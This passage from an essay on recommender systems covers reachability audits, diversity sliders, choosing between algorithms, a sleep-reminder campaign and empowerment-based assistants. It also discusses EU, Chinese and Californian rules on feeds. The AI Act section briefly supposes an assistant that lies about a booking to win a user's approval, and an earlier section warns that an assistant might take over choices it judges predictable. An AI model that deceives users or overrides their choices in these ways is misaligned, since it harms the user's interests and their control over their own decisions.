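They also prove that reachability doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In the example, the service could give each film a third number that makes all four lists equal in geometric length. The true-crime film becomes (1, 1, 2.65) and the cookery film (0, 0, 3), while the thriller and the documentary get a third number of 0. The predictions stay the same as long as every user's third number is 0. But a user whose ratings move her to (1, 1, 2.65) now gets the true-crime film, which scores 9, against 7.9 for the cookery film and 3 for each of the others. The proof assumes that users can rate enough varied items and that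 ratings have no upper or lower limit, although real star ratings have both.

Auditors who can't see inside a system can test it with software that acts as users. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built recommenders from public data and had AI agents try to steer them toward chosen kinds of items. The best group of agents had found about 55 percent of its targets after 200 rounds. After 20 rounds, agents had found 19.6 percent of the war films but only 6.8 percent of the film noir. Zhou and colleagues call the 55 percent a strict upper bound, but their experiment can't establish that, because better agents might find more.

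Adding randomness has another drawback. In experiments in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024), more randomness gave users more influence over their own recommendations, but potentially gave other users more influence over those recommendations too.

Reachability fits the range-of-options criterion because it depends on what Maria could get, not on what she wants. But it doesn't fully measure her effective options, because she would have to know that giving one clip five stars would bring her a documentary, and she might have to exaggerate her rating to get it. The test also leaves out search and counts a tenth thriller as much as a first documentary. An auditor could fix the last problem by testing whether each user can reach every important category with little effort.

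### Controls in the interface

The simplest way to let Maria widen her slate is to give her a control for it. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) tested such a control on MovieLens with 1,859 active users over six weeks. One group got an extra row of broad recommendations, another got the row and a slider with five levels of diversity, and a third got neither.

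People hardly used the slider. Those with varied rating histories moved it 0.93 times on average, and those with narrower histories 0.67 times. The slider made no consistent difference to the variety of the films people rated. On the researchers' scale, variety was slightly higher with the slider for users with varied histories (0.364, compared with 0.346 without any new feature) and slightly lower for the others (0.344, compared with 0.365).

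The slider may have helped users with narrower histories. In the three months after the experiment, those who had had it viewed 2.4 film pages per session, compared with 1.7 for those who had had no new feature. But users with varied histories added fewer films to their wishlists while they had the slider. Some of these results may be due to chance, because there were many comparisons and the differences were modest. In a survey afterwards, the plain row of broad recommendations was associated with higher satisfaction than the slider, so offering variety may work better than asking people to adjust it.

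Many people don't see narrowing as a problem. In interviews before the experiment, 12 of 16 users said they had felt pigeonholed by recommendations, but of the 10 who expressed an attitude toward this, 6 were neutral. Under the idealized-preference standard, their indifference counts for less if they don't know what they are missing.

*Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial of a feed in which users could switch on a more diverse ranking. Users clicked on about 65 percent of the standard recommendations and 62 percent of the diverse ones. The researchers conclude that people prefer personalization by default but value being able to choose diversity. The gap is small, and clicks are a poor test of the diverse ranking, because a ranking that introduces people to unfamiliar things should be expected to get fewer clicks.

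The effect of encouraging people to explore may not last either. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week study by Liang and Willemsen in which Spotify users explored more at first and then gradually less. In another experiment it describes, nudges such as showing what other readers or experts liked led people to choose more varied books but spend less time on the app. A company that judges its features by time spent would probably drop such a nudge.

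*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) argues that explaining an algorithm makes people more aware of it without giving them real control, and recommends letting them learn by changing settings and watching what happens. A recommender that works from a written profile makes this easier. As *SteerEval* (2026) explains, users could edit the text to correct mistakes or give detailed instructions. If Maria's profile wrongly said that she dislikes documentaries, she could delete that sentence instead of working out which clips to rate.

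Designers can also build limits into the recommender, which protects people who never open a settings page. One option is to penalize the recommender for shifting users' tastes, though this requires a baseline to measure the shift against. Another is to personalize only part of the selection. In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) found that limited personalization at an established news organization increased the diversity of content and the share of the catalog that the site recommended in a trial.

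### Letting people choose the algorithm

Users could choose among recommenders from competing companies instead of adjusting a single one. This would help them only if they could recognize the better ones. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether they can.

The 284 Americans in the analysis chose among lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk. One algorithm then ranked the lotteries by how much that person should value them. The other also favored lotteries that were cheap for an imaginary platform to provide. Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, which they knew only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

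The second algorithm made people worse off, because the lotteries they chose were worth about $0.70 less on average. People seemed to notice some difference, since they picked the top item 45 percent of the time with the first algorithm and 21 percent with the second.

Participants then got a dollar, which they could keep or spend to raise their chance of getting one of the algorithms for ten more choices. They paid an average of $0.14 for the better one, but the amount was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Their gains, the time they saved and the order of the algorithms together explained about 3 percent of the variation in what they paid.

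The low average payment isn't itself a mistake, because spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50 to 100 percent. That was worthwhile only if the better algorithm would earn a person at least $2 more, which it never did. It is more worrying that people who benefited a lot from the better algorithm paid about the same as people who benefited little. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

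The task was easier than choosing a feed in that the lotteries stated their probabilities, but harder in that nobody told participants what the algorithms were for. A label such as "ranks by what you value" might have helped. Maria's choice would be even harder if she had to judge a feed by what it left out. If her tastes had already changed, she might also choose the algorithm that changed them.

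### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Attempts to help users can also go wrong because the recommender learns from them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

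The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign, and total use by 2.18 percent. These averages include everyone in the group, although only 18 percent of them received a reminder. The effect on late-night use was still 3.6 percent eight weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have watched, and that it adjusted their feeds after they responded to the celebrity video promoted by the campaign. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9 percent higher than in the comparison group, while the shares about books and current affairs were 2.4 and 1.3 percent lower. These changes are small, with games going only from about 3.9 to 4.1 percent of the feed, but the campaign promoted at most one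 video per person.

Two findings support this explanation. Recommendations increased most in categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content, and the time people spent on live streams, which the feed's algorithm doesn't rank, didn't change. Other findings fit it less well. The share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6 percent after the campaign, much less than the share of games did. People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, but they can't fully rule out that the videos simply made people like the platform more.

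A platform could test the explanation by repeating the campaign and excluding one group's responses from the algorithm's training data. If late-night use rose only in the other group, the algorithm's learning would be the cause. An experiment with documentaries could use the same precaution, because a few clicks on a war film out of curiosity might otherwise fill Maria's feed with war films. Either way, a platform should keep measuring after an intervention ends, and should record what its recommender shows as well as what people do.

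### Rewarding an assistant for the user's influence

A more ambitious approach is to give an AI assistant a goal that includes keeping the user's options open. One candidate is empowerment, which in this technical sense measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it for artificial agents in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). In words, it is the greatest amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry about the state that follows. In symbols:

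E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the action and S′ is the later state. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The formula takes the maximum over all possible p(a), the probabilities of choosing each action. If each action reliably leads to one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. For example, Maria has 2 bits of empowerment if her four buttons play four different films, and 0 bits if they all play the same thriller.

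In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, so that it could help without first guessing the person's goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their coding assistant writes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions. The study was small and tested only help with code, so it doesn't show whether the method protects people's tastes.

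Unlike measures based on preferences, the formula doesn't let a system lower the value of an option just by making the person predictable. If one button plays a thriller and another a documentary, Maria has 1 bit of empowerment whether she picks the thriller 60 or 98 percent of the time. But the coding assistant estimates which decisions matter from how predictable the person's next words are. Measured by Maria's actual choices, the buttons would carry 0.97 bits at 60 percent and 0.14 at 98 percent. An assistant that used such an estimate might start choosing thrillers for her because her choice no longer seemed to be a real decision.

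Influence over outcomes also differs from capability, which concerns valuable options. A choice among a thousand thrillers gives Maria almost 10 bits of empowerment, while a choice between one thriller and one documentary gives her 1 bit. When actions have reliable results, empowerment amounts to counting outcomes, so it has the same weakness as Pattanaik and Xu's rule. It also counts actions she doesn't know she can take, unless the designer leaves them out. An assistant that increases her empowerment may also reduce someone else's, as Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found in simulations in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025).

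A designer could bring the measure closer to capability by counting only actions the user knows how to take and only outcomes that differ in important ways, such as becoming informed about local politics. Someone would then have to choose which outcomes count, as with any list of capabilities.

### What the law requires

The European Union already requires some services to offer an alternative to the personalized feed. Article 38 of its Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines, which are designated by the European Commission and have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that is "not based on profiling". Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests. The rule covers an AI assistant only if it is part of a designated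 service.

The rule resembles the range-of-options criterion because it gives people an alternative whether or not they want it. But it doesn't require the alternative to be varied or to be the default. A list of the most popular videos would satisfy it. A chronological feed might too, although on X such a feed can still reflect accounts that people followed because of the algorithm.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms that offer several recommender options to make it easy to switch between them at any time. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court applied the Act in preliminary proceedings brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta. The court ordered Meta to make the feeds without profiling easier to find on Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands, and to stop returning users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In the terms of the capability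 approach, the court required the option to be effective, not just nominal.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from their recommenders, including risks to media pluralism, which again concerns the range of what people can encounter. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data for studying these risks. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Without this access, outsiders can't make many of the measurements this kind of regulation depends on.

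In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and suggested changes including screen-time breaks at night. The sleep-reminder experiment is a reason to test such breaks over several months before relying on them.

China has similar rules. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. Services must also let users choose or delete the labels that the system uses to describe them. These rules also concern users' options. In 2024, California passed a law that instead requires a parent's consent before a company gives a child a feed based on the child's data. That law is closer to the idealized-preference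 standard, but it uses the parent's judgment in place of what the child would want on reflection.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to that standard. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

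An assistant that lied to a user about a booking to win approval could fall under the ban if the lie did serious harm. Maria's year of thrillers almost certainly would not, because the service never deceived her and losing interest in documentaries is hardly significant harm in the legal sense. Even in a more serious case, a regulator would have to establish what the person would have decided without the technique. This is feasible for a single purchase after a false statement, but much harder for a taste that formed over a year of recommendations.
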